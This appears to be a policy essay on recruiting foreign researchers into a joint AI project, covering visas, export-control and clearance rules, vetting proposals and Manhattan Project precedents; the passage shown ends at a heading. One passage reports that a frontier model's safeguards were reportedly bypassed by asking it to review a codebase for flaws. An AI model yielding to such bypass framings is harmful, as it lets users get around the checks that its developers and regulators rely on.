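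A project based in the European Union can hire from the largest pool of people who need no visa, because citizens of any member state can work in the others. Citizens of other countries can apply for the EU Blue Card, which requires a job contract of at least six months and a minimum salary, but Ireland and Denmark do not take part. Interface reports that French visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9% in 2025, while those for skills and talent rose by 1.4%. For the first time in years, more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than from Europe to the United States.

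In January 2026 the EU also concluded a trade agreement with India, along with a separate framework on migration. Once in force, the trade agreement will open legal routes for Indian professionals in 17 service sectors, including IT and research. A European project could therefore hire more Indians even if India never joined it.

In October 2025, China introduced the K visa for young scientists and engineers, which doesn't require an employer's invitation. Many Chinese commenters objected that their own graduates were struggling to find work. Since China already trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, it probably has more to gain from persuading emigrants to return than from recruiting foreigners.

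### What migrant researchers have achieved

In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger studied an extreme case of individual recruitment. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities in 1933, and many chemists among them went to the United States, where employers could hire them without Germany's cooperation.

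The three economists compared the émigrés' technical fields with those of other German chemists, counting patents by American inventors in both groups between 1920 and 1970. After 1933, patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were already growing quickly in America, the economists also predicted the émigré fields from the earlier work of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they went to the United States. They still found a substantial increase. Most of it came from new researchers whom the émigrés attracted to their fields, while inventors who already worked there became no more productive.

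George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the arrival of Soviet mathematicians after 1991 in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). They compared Americans whose specialities overlapped with Soviet strengths with those in other fields, and found that the first group published less and were more likely to move to lower-ranked universities. They found no sign that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of mathematics in the United States, probably because the number of university posts hardly grew.

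The difference matters for a joint project, where computing power might be as scarce as professorships were in the 1990s. If the project can run only a fixed number of large experiments, an excellent recruit's experiments may mostly replace other people's. Choosing better experiments would still help a great deal, but beyond some point extra researchers would add little, whether they were hired individually or joined through their home state's membership.

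Medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, provide evidence about people at the very top of the talent range. *Why U.S. Immigration Matters for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli, Gaulé and Smith, 2023) traced their careers and found that those who moved to the United States were up to six times as productive in research as similarly talented medallists elsewhere. Selection must explain part of the gap, because a teenage score cannot capture ambition or later development, and American doctoral programmes pick the most promising applicants. The paper also found that many medallists from poorer countries stayed at home because they lacked money for study, and it estimated that removing such barriers for top talent could raise global scientific output by 42%.

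*Invisible Geniuses* (2020), an earlier paper by Agarwal and Gaulé, found that among International Mathematical Olympiad contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries. A project could reach some of the talented people in poorer countries by paying for scholarships, without giving up votes or equity. But the results would take years, and AI may advance too fast for that to help.

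The gains look much smaller for ordinary H-1B workers. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won H-1B visa lotteries with companies that lost. An extra H-1B worker had no detectable effect on a firm's patents on average and largely replaced another employee. The paper probably has the most reliable design of all these studies, because chance decided who got a visa, but very few of the workers it covers were AI researchers.

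None of this shows how many leading researchers would agree to move. In a 2019 survey published as *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 524 researchers about moving. All had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or a similar conference. The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Professional opportunities influenced more respondents than any other factor. Just under half cared about a country's immigration policies, and around a quarter said that current immigration difficulties were a deciding factor.

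The survey is now mainly of historical interest. It predates the boom in Chinese AI companies and the recent American restrictions, and people's stated plans to move are a poor predictor of what they do. But its ranking of priorities is plausible and should encourage anyone planning a project outside the United States. Good visas help, but access to the best models and the most computing power would probably attract more people.

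### Hiring people where they live

A researcher in Zurich can start a training run in a Texan data centre over the internet, as long as the company and the export rules allow it. To hire researchers where they live, the employer sets up a local subsidiary, which employs them under local law and needs no visa for anyone already entitled to work there.

American companies already hire through foreign offices when they can't get visas. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2024) found that after the H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, companies that had depended heavily on the visas expanded their foreign offices faster than companies that had not. Glennon confirmed the pattern using later visa lotteries. For each visa the government refused, multinational companies hired about 0.4 people abroad on average, and the most international ones hired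 about 0.9. Many of the jobs were in research and development, and they went mainly to Canada, India and China.

For the most international firms, almost every refused visa moved a job abroad. Glennon counted jobs and did not track individuals, and the person hired in Bengaluru or Vancouver was often not the one who had lost the visa lottery. The same thing seems to be happening now. Reuters reports that changes in visa processing have affected companies' expansion plans, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is moving to expand its operations in India.

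The work that frontier laboratories do abroad varies by city.

| City | Main laboratories | Type of work |
|---|---|---|
| London | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Frontier research. Google DeepMind has its headquarters here, and OpenAI announced in February 2026 that London would be its largest research centre outside the United States |
| Zurich | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Research, with particular strength in models that handle images as well as text |
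| Paris | Meta, Google DeepMind | Research, including much of the work on Meta's first Llama language model |
| Singapore | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | A Google DeepMind team works on reasoning in its Gemini models; OpenAI's office mostly serves customers |
| Bengaluru | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Google and Microsoft have long-standing research laboratories; Anthropic's office, which it announced in 2025, is mainly for Indian customers |

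DeepMind's London office shows that a foreign office can do research of the highest quality. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and kept it in London, where its staff developed AlphaFold, a system for predicting protein structures. Two of them received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. Google, an American company, got it without Britain having to join a joint AI project.

Bengaluru has the world's largest AI workforce by Interface's count and more than 880 "global capability centres", which are offices where multinationals do their own technical and administrative work. But employers still tend to treat it as a source of cheap labour. Interface quotes a median software salary of $12,000, against $131,450 in the United States. A joint project that offered frontier research jobs there at far above local pay could probably hire almost anyone it wanted. Companies' decisions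 about where to put frontier research seem to limit how much of it happens in Bengaluru now, and India's membership in a joint project would not automatically change those decisions.

Small research offices are also easy to lose. OpenAI opened its Zurich office in December 2024 with three well-known researchers from Google DeepMind, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, and Meta hired all three six months later. Meta has also lost researchers in Paris, where two of the people behind Llama left in 2023 to found Mistral, now France's leading AI company, with a researcher from Google DeepMind. France gained a national laboratory from people whom American firms had trained, so a foreign office can benefit its host country in ways the employer doesn't want.

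Hiring through foreign offices has mostly stopped working in China. Microsoft opened a laboratory in Beijing in 1998, where Kaiming He and three colleagues developed their very deep neural networks in 2015. As relations between the American and Chinese governments got worse, Microsoft asked hundreds of its China-based AI and cloud staff in 2024 to consider moving to other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in China. An American-led project could hardly open a research office there without an agreement between the two governments.

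### How home states respond

The Chinese government tries to keep some of its AI specialists from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that it had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that the Americans would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports to its parent company. These measures seem to apply to a small group at important companies. Ordinary Chinese students and engineers can still go abroad, and how many do so depends more on American visas and jobs in China than on these restrictions.

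China also pays people to return. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, disappeared from public view after American investigators began investigating its members. Reuters reported in August 2023 that a programme called Qiming, under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had partly replaced it. Qiming recruits specialists in sensitive fields such as semiconductors and does not publish their names. It offers a signing bonus of 3 million to 5 million yuan, then worth $420,000 to $700,000, and help with buying a home.

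Such schemes recruit good scientists, but not usually the very best. Shi, Liu and Wang studied the branch of Thousand Talents for younger researchers in a 2023 paper in *Science*. Those who accepted were well above average for their generation, but those who declined tended to have stronger records. After returning, the recruits published more papers as lead scientists than comparable colleagues who stayed abroad, mainly because China gave them more money and larger teams. If this also holds for AI, a rival project would find it easiest to keep its very best researchers, but might lose those in the next tier to anyone who offers them their own laboratories.

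India offers much weaker incentives. Its Ramanujan Fellowship, for scientists who return from abroad, has paid 135,000 rupees a month, less than $20,000 a year, plus a research grant. Another scheme, VAJRA, avoids the problem of low salaries by paying overseas scientists to spend one to three months a year at an Indian institution. India puts no general restrictions on researchers who want to leave, so a project doesn't need the government's help to recruit them.

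Whether emigration harms the home state depends on who leaves and what the others do afterwards. Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) measures how the 1933 dismissals affected German university departments. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage lasted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings to Allied bombing did only a quarter as much harm, and departments recovered fairly soon. Losing outstanding scientists was especially damaging. A country with a few world-class AI groups could therefore suffer badly if a foreign project hired the leaders of those groups.

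Other studies find gains for the country of origin. Marta Prato's *The Global Race for Talent* (2025) followed inventors who moved between Europe and the United States. They patented 33% more per year after migrating, and their former collaborators at home patented 16% more, presumably because they kept in touch and learned from the migrants' new colleagues. That benefit would be smaller if the migrants joined a secret project, because they could not discuss their work with friends at home.

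The chance to emigrate can also lead more people to train. When the United States admitted more foreign nurses in the early 2000s, many Filipinos took up nursing, and most of them never left. Abarcar and Theoharides (2024) estimated that the Philippines gained nine additional licensed nurses for each one who emigrated. Khanna and Morales argue that H-1B visas had a similar effect in India, where the hope of an American job drew students into computer science and returning workers helped build the software industry.

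Nursing schools can expand quickly, but a country may have only a handful of people who can supervise a doctorate in frontier AI. India has a very large pool of engineers, so it can probably lose many of them without much harm and may well benefit. Smaller countries that depend on a few leading research groups have more reason to ask for something in return.

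## What may a foreign researcher see once hired?

American export and security clearance rules determine which parts of a laboratory's work a foreign researcher may see. The export rules already apply to unclassified technology, and the clearance rules would matter most if governments classified the joint project.

### Classified information

The United States classifies secrets as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Citizens who need to see them can apply for a security clearance, but non-citizens can't have one at any level, even after decades in the country with a green card. The most a non-citizen can get is a Limited Access Authorization, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, guidance from the Pentagon agency that handles clearances for contractors. The authorization covers specified information, up to the Secret level, for one programme or project, and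 ends when the project does.

Paragraph 117.10(k) of eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for companies that handle government secrets, requires them to make "every effort" to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The government can make an exception in "rare circumstances", when a non-citizen has unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract and no citizen who has a clearance or could get one is readily available. A senior official at the agency that awarded the contract must approve the exception.

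A joint project could probably meet these conditions for a few famous specialists, but hardly for several hundred foreign engineers, because it would have to argue in each case that no American could do the job.

The permit also excludes Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data, intelligence, and the systems that protect government communications. If governments classified the weights of a frontier model as Top Secret, no foreign citizen, British or Chinese, could work with them under this rule. The permit covers secrets supplied by another government only if that government consents in writing. Needing that consent could be a constant nuisance in a joint project with several contributing governments.

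Even at the Secret level, foreign researchers may see only what a US disclosure official has found releasable to their country of citizenship. Access therefore depends on relations between governments. If a British engineer and an equally gifted Indian engineer want to work on the same Secret training method, Washington decides whether the method is releasable to each country based on what it is willing to let that country's government know. The engineers' own records do not affect this decision.

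If India joined the project and gained a right to its results, more information would presumably become releasable to India, so Indian employees could see more. But the Top Secret limit and the requirement that no American be available would remain unless the governments also agreed to waive them.

Before applying for the permit, the employer must obtain a written decision on disclosure to the applicant's country, or an export licence from the State Department. The official in charge of the programme must endorse the application, and the employer needs an approved plan for controlling what the applicant can see. The government then runs the kind of investigation it uses for Top Secret clearances, although the applicant can receive nothing above Secret. A non-citizen must wait for the investigation to finish before starting work, whereas an American can often start on a temporary clearance.

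A Defense Department checklist, in a copy published by STIG Viewer (2025), limits the permit to people who do not represent a foreign government. An Indian citizen hired by a Californian laboratory could therefore qualify, but a scientist posted to the project by the Indian government could not. Member states would need a separate agreement to send their own staff. NATO has such an agreement for its own secrets. Citizens of a member country can see NATO information for a specific NATO contract if their home government certifies that it has cleared them, which an employer could not do on its own.

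Membership could even make classified work harder for the employer. If a foreign government could influence a US company's management in a way that might expose secrets, the same rulebook bars the company from receiving classified information until it adopts protective measures. For example, if a foreign owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company, a cleared American may have to serve as an outside director. Forethought's plan gives some countries board seats and leaves 48% of the equity to holders other than the United States, so the project or its contractor would probably need such measures. Hiring foreigners as ordinary employees does not raise this problem.

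The US government could relax much of this without a treaty. The rulebook binds contractors but leaves federal agencies free to give people access under other presidential orders and disclosure policies. Researchers who could get access that way would not count as additional talent.

### Export control and nationality

Most of a frontier laboratory's knowledge is unclassified, so the export rules matter more for now. The main ones are the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They restrict the release of source code and controlled technology, but not the hiring of foreigners. Controlled technology means the information needed to develop, produce or use certain products. Under the text BIS publishes, letting someone inspect the material or explaining it aloud counts as a release.

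An employer needs a licence to release controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States if it would need one to send that technology to the person's home country. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* also explain that the rules do not cover published information, or research that the researchers are free to publish and ordinarily would. A university group that publishes everything can therefore usually admit anyone. Frontier laboratories keep their best methods secret, so they can't rely on this exemption.

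BIS generally goes by a researcher's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Its FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain, who counts as British in Britain, on a visit to Germany and in the United States for as long as that residence lasts. An Indian researcher who settled in Britain after three years on a Global Talent visa could therefore take a job in California under the export rules for Britain, even if India had no agreement with any country.

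The deemed-export rule stops applying to a researcher who gets a US green card. At current EB-2 waits, a Chinese engineer may therefore be exempt eight years before an Indian colleague who applied on the same day.

What a researcher without a green card may see depends largely on how the US government treats their country. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, point out that employers can release certain controlled technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. In 2018 the United States made India eligible for one of these exceptions, Strategic Trade Authorization, without requiring India to join a research project.

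If no exception applies, the employer must submit a separate licence application for each researcher. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the application should include the researcher's place of birth, every citizenship, education, jobs, publications and military service, and explain any gaps. BIS's policy is to approve the application if the employer accepts the conditions and there is no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. Until the licence is granted, the employer must keep the researcher away from the controlled work. The licence, and with it the researcher's access, lasts only as long as their visa and work permission are valid.

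It is less clear which parts of frontier AI are controlled. In January 2025, a Commerce Department rule added a category for the weights of advanced models to the regulations. The department announced four months later that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but the category was still in the regulations in April 2026. Khawam and Schnabel argue that a model's answers can also be controlled technology, for example when an employee tests an unreleased model's knowledge of chemical weapons. A laboratory therefore can't always tell in advance whether a session with the model will involve an export.

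Weapons information falls under stricter rules, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military equipment and the technical data needed to design, make or use it. A general-purpose chatbot is not military equipment, but safety tests of its weapons knowledge might produce such data. ITAR also treats nationality differently. According to CustomsMobile's *Title 22*, a February 2026 copy of the rules, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person is a permanent resident or has ever been a citizen.

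In an example from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a Haitian who becomes a Canadian citizen is Canadian under the Commerce rules but both Canadian and Haitian under ITAR. The State Department proposed in 2022 to stop counting citizenships that people no longer hold, but the February 2026 text of ITAR still counted them.

This matters most for people who used to be Chinese citizens. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014) set out a policy of denying arms licences for China, and Khawam and Schnabel confirm that it still applies to Chinese nationals. The ITAR definition in eCFR's *Foreign person*, like the Commerce rules, does not count green-card holders as foreign persons.

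### Four researchers at one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in California works for the joint project and employs four foreign citizens. One is British and one is Indian, both on temporary visas. The third is a Chinese citizen with a US green card. The fourth was born a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and is also on a temporary visa. No government has yet made a special agreement for the project's staff.

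| Researcher | Classified information | Commerce export rules | Weapons data under ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| British citizen | Up to Secret, if releasable to Britain | Release counts as an export to Britain | Needs a licence or exemption for Britain |
| Indian citizen | Up to Secret, if releasable to India | Release counts as an export to India | Needs a licence or exemption for India |
| Chinese citizen with US green card | Up to Secret, if releasable to China, so almost certainly nothing | No licence needed | No licence needed |
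| Chinese-born Canadian citizen | Up to Secret, if releasable to Canada | Release counts as an export to Canada | Release counts as an export to both Canada and China, so refusal is likely |

Every entry in the classified column also depends on the other conditions for a Limited Access Authorization, including the lack of an available American.

The Chinese citizen with a green card can see any export-controlled technology in the building, including weapons data, without a licence. But the green card does not help with classified information, because the clearance rulebook goes by citizenship. An archived BIS answer on the exact case of the Canadian who used to be a Chinese citizen treats the person as Canadian. The clearance rulebook does the same, since Canada is now this researcher's only country of citizenship. But under ITAR, the former Chinese citizenship still counts.

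Canada's membership in the project would not by itself solve the Canadian's problem with ITAR. ITAR has exemptions for Canada and for defence trade among Australia, Britain and the United States, as Lexaris' *General Policies and Provisions* shows. But an exemption for exports to Canada might not cover a release that also counts as an export to China, so the negotiators would have to deal with former citizenships explicitly.

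Membership would be more useful to the British and Indian researchers, who have only one citizenship each. Washington could then release more information to their governments and require fewer licences for their citizens. The obvious solution for the Chinese citizen is to become a US citizen.

### Work outside the United States

These rules also apply in offices abroad if the technology is American. If a London office shows controlled American technology to an Indian employee, the release normally counts as a re-export to India, unless the employee has become a permanent resident or citizen of Britain. BIS exempts some releases by organisations abroad to their foreign staff. Classified work is more restricted. DCSA prohibits contractors from assigning foreign employees outside the United States to programmes involving access to classified information, so a classified project run by an American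 contractor could make little use of foreign researchers in its Zurich office.

A project without the United States could use its host state's clearance rules, which may be less strict than American ones. In Britain, the ordinary Security Check usually requires about five years' residence but not British citizenship, although some posts are open only to citizens. An Indian researcher who had lived in London for several years might therefore qualify for secret work there, but would need a rare exception to do similar work in San Francisco.

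But such a project would probably still train its models on American chips. The unenforced model-weights rule would extend American export law to advanced weights trained abroad in data centres with certain controlled chips, wherever the weights went next. Washington could revive the rule and use it to interfere with a rival project.

Wilson Sonsini warned that foreign employers could break anti-discrimination or human rights laws in Australia, Canada and the European Union by considering employees' past citizenships and countries of birth, as the American ITAR rules have required.

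### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence to export or transfer either model to any other country, or to release it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), the letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

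Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models remained available. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government was worried about the models' safeguards because officials had reportedly found ways around them (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Two days after the order, a senior official blamed it on the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

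Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, someone had got around Fable's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release, and nobody had found a general way to defeat them. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that the standard applied to Fable would stop almost every new release in the industry.

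The safeguards are hard to judge from these accounts, since the government's evidence was not public and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw. But neither side's argument was about the company's foreign staff. If a user can bypass a model's safeguards, an American criminal can exploit that as easily as a foreign one. The department probably based the order on nationality because export law gives it much more power over foreigners' access than over Americans'.

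Of the four researchers above, only the Chinese citizen with the green card would have kept legal access, while the British, Indian and Canadian citizens would have lost it.

A joint project's members could ask for protection against orders like this, but the breadth of the exemption would matter. If the government's aim was to take a faulty product off the market, exempting every citizen of every allied country would have defeated it. Exempting only the few hundred vetted employees whose research a joint project needs would have undermined that aim far less. The government could have granted that exemption without a treaty, though a treaty might have made the exemption harder to withdraw.

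The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Miller reported that it did so after reviewing the security concerns, and Just Security described two weeks of negotiations with the company. The decision covered only these two models, and the department could send a similar letter about any laboratory's next model.

According to The Information, as cited by Khawam and Schnabel, administration officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of all US laboratories from frontier models. Industry objections kept the proposal out of an executive order that June. CSET estimated that in July 2023 roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A ban would affect fewer people than that, because many of them have green cards or have become citizens, but laboratories do not publish the numbers.

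A future order might also be easier to impose. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers. The government would have faced fewer complaints from Americans, and perhaps less pressure to end the order quickly.

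### Control plans and graded vetting

Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreigners under the deemed-export rule for decades. They rely on technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

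Khawam and Schnabel want frontier laboratories to adopt these plans with one important change, which is to record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. An aircraft manufacturer can record who opened a file containing a controlled design, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

They would also vary the vetting according to how much harm each person could do:

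| Employee's access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with little need for controlled information | Check immigration status and government watch lists |
| Use of unreleased models, or tests involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Also review "substantive contacts" with countries of concern |
| Ability to move raw weights or switch off safeguards | Much deeper scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks |

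The idea of reviewing substantive contacts comes from an ITAR provision on certain transfers. Under the provision, these contacts include regular travel to a country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the most sensitive jobs, laboratories could adapt the government's clearance guidelines, which cover foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

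This would be much better than judging people by passport alone. Most employees could get on with their work, and the laboratory would need licences for only a small number of roles. But a review of contacts could exclude many of the same people as a nationality rule. A Chinese researcher who visits their parents every year and phones them every week has regular travel and continuing contact, and most immigrants do something similar. The result would depend on whether reviewers could distinguish ordinary family ties from dangerous ones.

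A control plan also doesn't replace a licence. A laboratory with an excellent plan would still have to apply separately for each Chinese national who needed controlled technology. Under ITAR it could expect a refusal, so it would probably have to keep those employees out of weapons-related tests. According to BIS's FAQs, people disclose technical secrets most effectively by working side by side. This applies to any small research team. Logs can help a laboratory discover and report a release, but only after it has happened.

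Control plans work best when the controlled material is a small part of the job. The June order controlled all of Mythos 5, which a researcher could hardly improve without using it. Careful vetting would not have exempted anyone from the order.

State law is another obstacle to vetting. Most frontier laboratories are headquartered in California, where employers that commission an outside investigation of a worker must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and let the worker request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent employers from checking for foreign influence, because companies should not share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the rules only for a defined group of sensitive AI jobs.

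### Government help with vetting

The government could do some of the vetting itself. A week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help.

Intelligence agencies have information that no private investigator can buy. Khawam and Schnabel propose that the agencies keep the sensitive material to themselves and tell the laboratory only whether they recommend giving the employee access. This might also reduce the difficulty with Californian law, because the company would have less to disclose.

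The memorandum directed agencies to build partnerships, but a working vetting service would also need staff, money and a procedure. Companies would have to volunteer for it. An employee whom the agencies advised against might never learn why or get a chance to correct a mistake. The government would also gain influence over who could work on a company's best models, which some companies might not want after the events of June. Unless the Commerce Department accepted the recommendations, an employee who had passed would still need a licence for controlled technology.

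American agencies would also find it harder to check someone's past in Shanghai or Bengaluru than in California. The home government may hold many of the relevant records. India or Britain might share them without joining the project, though membership would give them a stronger reason to do so.

### Faster citizenship

In April 2026, Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI proposed faster citizenship for foreign AI researchers, which would remove more restrictions than any vetting scheme. A naturalised American is not a foreign person under either set of export rules, whatever citizenship they held before, and can apply for a full security clearance. The Chinese-born Canadian would no longer have a problem with ITAR, and the Chinese citizen with the green card would no longer need a permit that depended on what the US government would release to China.

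The Indian researcher would benefit least unless Congress also changed the green-card system. Eliminating the five-year wait between a green card and citizenship would not shorten the much longer queue for the green card itself. The government can already waive most of the residence requirement for people who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security or intelligence, but for no more than five a year. A programme for hundreds of AI researchers would need new legislation, and its sponsors would have to explain why these immigrants should go ahead of doctors and others who have waited just as long.

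Citizenship also doesn't guarantee a clearance. Investigators assess American citizens for foreign influence and foreign preference too, so they could still turn down a naturalised researcher with close family in China.

Some Indian and Chinese researchers would not want to give up their original citizenship, especially if they planned to go home in ten years. India offers many former citizens a lifelong right to live and work there, but not to vote. China has no equivalent, so a Chinese researcher who naturalised would need a visa or residence permit to move back.

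## What happened when the Manhattan Project used both routes?

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, got foreign scientists by both routes. Refugees from fascist Europe had taken jobs at American universities in the 1930s and then moved into bomb research. From late 1943 the British government also sent scientists, under an agreement between Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. The US Army ran the project from 1942 to 1946 under General Leslie Groves. At its peak it employed nearly 130,000 people, most of them building or running factories. Very few were foreign scientists, but they included several of the people in charge of the physics.

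### The refugees

Hans Bethe lost his post at a German university under the Nazis and moved to Cornell in 1935. Edward Teller, a Hungarian who had worked in Germany, went to George Washington University the same year. Enrico Fermi left Italy at the end of 1938 and joined Columbia. Nobody hired them to build a bomb, because scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. All three already lived in the US when its government began to need nuclear physicists.

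The refugees also helped start the programme. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as a source of weapons. A small group of foreign-born colleagues around Leo Szilard did most of the early campaigning for secrecy and government money.

The refugees who worked on the project are hard to count because they joined through many employers and some had already become Americans. Bethe and Teller became US citizens in 1941. Bethe later headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, and Teller led a group there that studied the hydrogen bomb. Fermi led the team that produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, while he was still a citizen of Italy, which was at war with the United States.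 Today's clearance rules would probably have barred him from that work.

Scientists who had recently come from abroad often had to pass extra background checks, especially if they came from Axis territory, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. But the project was short of trained people, so its leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what they could contribute. Groves put speed first, and in July 1943 he ordered his officers to clear J. Robert Oppenheimer, the American director of Los Alamos, despite Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, because Groves considered him essential.

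Once cleared, refugees worked under the same secrecy rule as Americans. They were supposed to know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. A division head like Bethe must have needed to know most of the bomb's design. Szilard told Congress after the war that the rule had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Groves thought it had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own work.

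### The Quebec Agreement

Britain had started earlier than the United States. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. They had time for the problem partly because Britain barred them from radar work as enemy aliens. A British committee confirmed their findings in July 1941 and passed its reports to the Americans. That August, American officials offered to combine the two countries' projects, but the British did not reply.

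By late 1942 the American project was far larger than the British one, and its leaders saw little reason to share it. In December Roosevelt agreed to limit what the British could learn. Britain responded by withholding information and scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. The British looked into building a bomb alone and concluded that it would come too late to affect the war in Europe.

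The two leaders settled the dispute in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which they signed on 19 August. Their stated aim was to pool "all available British and American brains and resources". Neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each would need the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to give information to third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the work. Scientists in the same field could exchange information fully, but the committee would have to approve arrangements for sharing information about the design and operation of large factories.

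Like Forethought's draft treaty for an AI project, the text contains nothing about visas, jobs or security checks. Officials had to work out afterwards who would go where. Groves and James Chadwick, the physicist who led the visiting scientists, known as the British Mission, did most of this work. In *The British Mission*, which draws on the work of the British official historian Margaret Gowing, Fakley (1983) considers their good relationship the most important reason the arrangement worked.

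### The British Mission

Chadwick gave up any idea of a separate British bomb during the war and sent the Americans nearly everyone they asked for.

| Place | Scientists from the British side | Work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 19 | Bomb design, especially the implosion method for plutonium | Most divisions, but not plutonium chemistry or metallurgy |
| Berkeley | About 35 | Separating uranium with electromagnets | Complete, including the factory in Tennessee |
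| New York | 16 at first | Separating uranium by gaseous diffusion | Reviewed the American design; all had left by autumn 1944 |
| Montreal | A joint British and Canadian laboratory | Reactors that use heavy water | Data from American research reactors, but not from those that made plutonium for bombs |

Groves had wanted the British at Los Alamos to work as a separate group under Chadwick, but the laboratory soon mixed them in with everyone else. Fakley counts six of the British team's 19 members as leaders of joint groups: Egon Bretscher, Frisch, Philip Moon, Peierls, William Penney and George Placzek. Other histories leave out Moon and Penney and count four.

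At least seven of the 19 were originally from other countries, including Germany, Austria, Poland, Russia and Switzerland. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, lists several who had fled to Britain to escape the Nazis. Britain had therefore hired refugees one at a time, as the United States had, and then sent them to America as part of its contribution.

Normally, members of the mission had to be British or American citizens. Frisch, who came from Austria, was neither when Chadwick invited him to go to America in 1943, so the British government rushed through his naturalisation in time for him to travel with the first group. Naturalisation made the British government responsible for him, although the Americans learned nothing new about him from it.

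Joseph Rotblat refused to do the same. He wanted to go home to Poland after the war and would not give up his citizenship, so the authorities waived the condition for him. He left the project at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb. The authorities could easily make an exception for one physicist whom Chadwick knew well, but a project with hundreds of such people would need a general rule.

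### French scientists in Montreal

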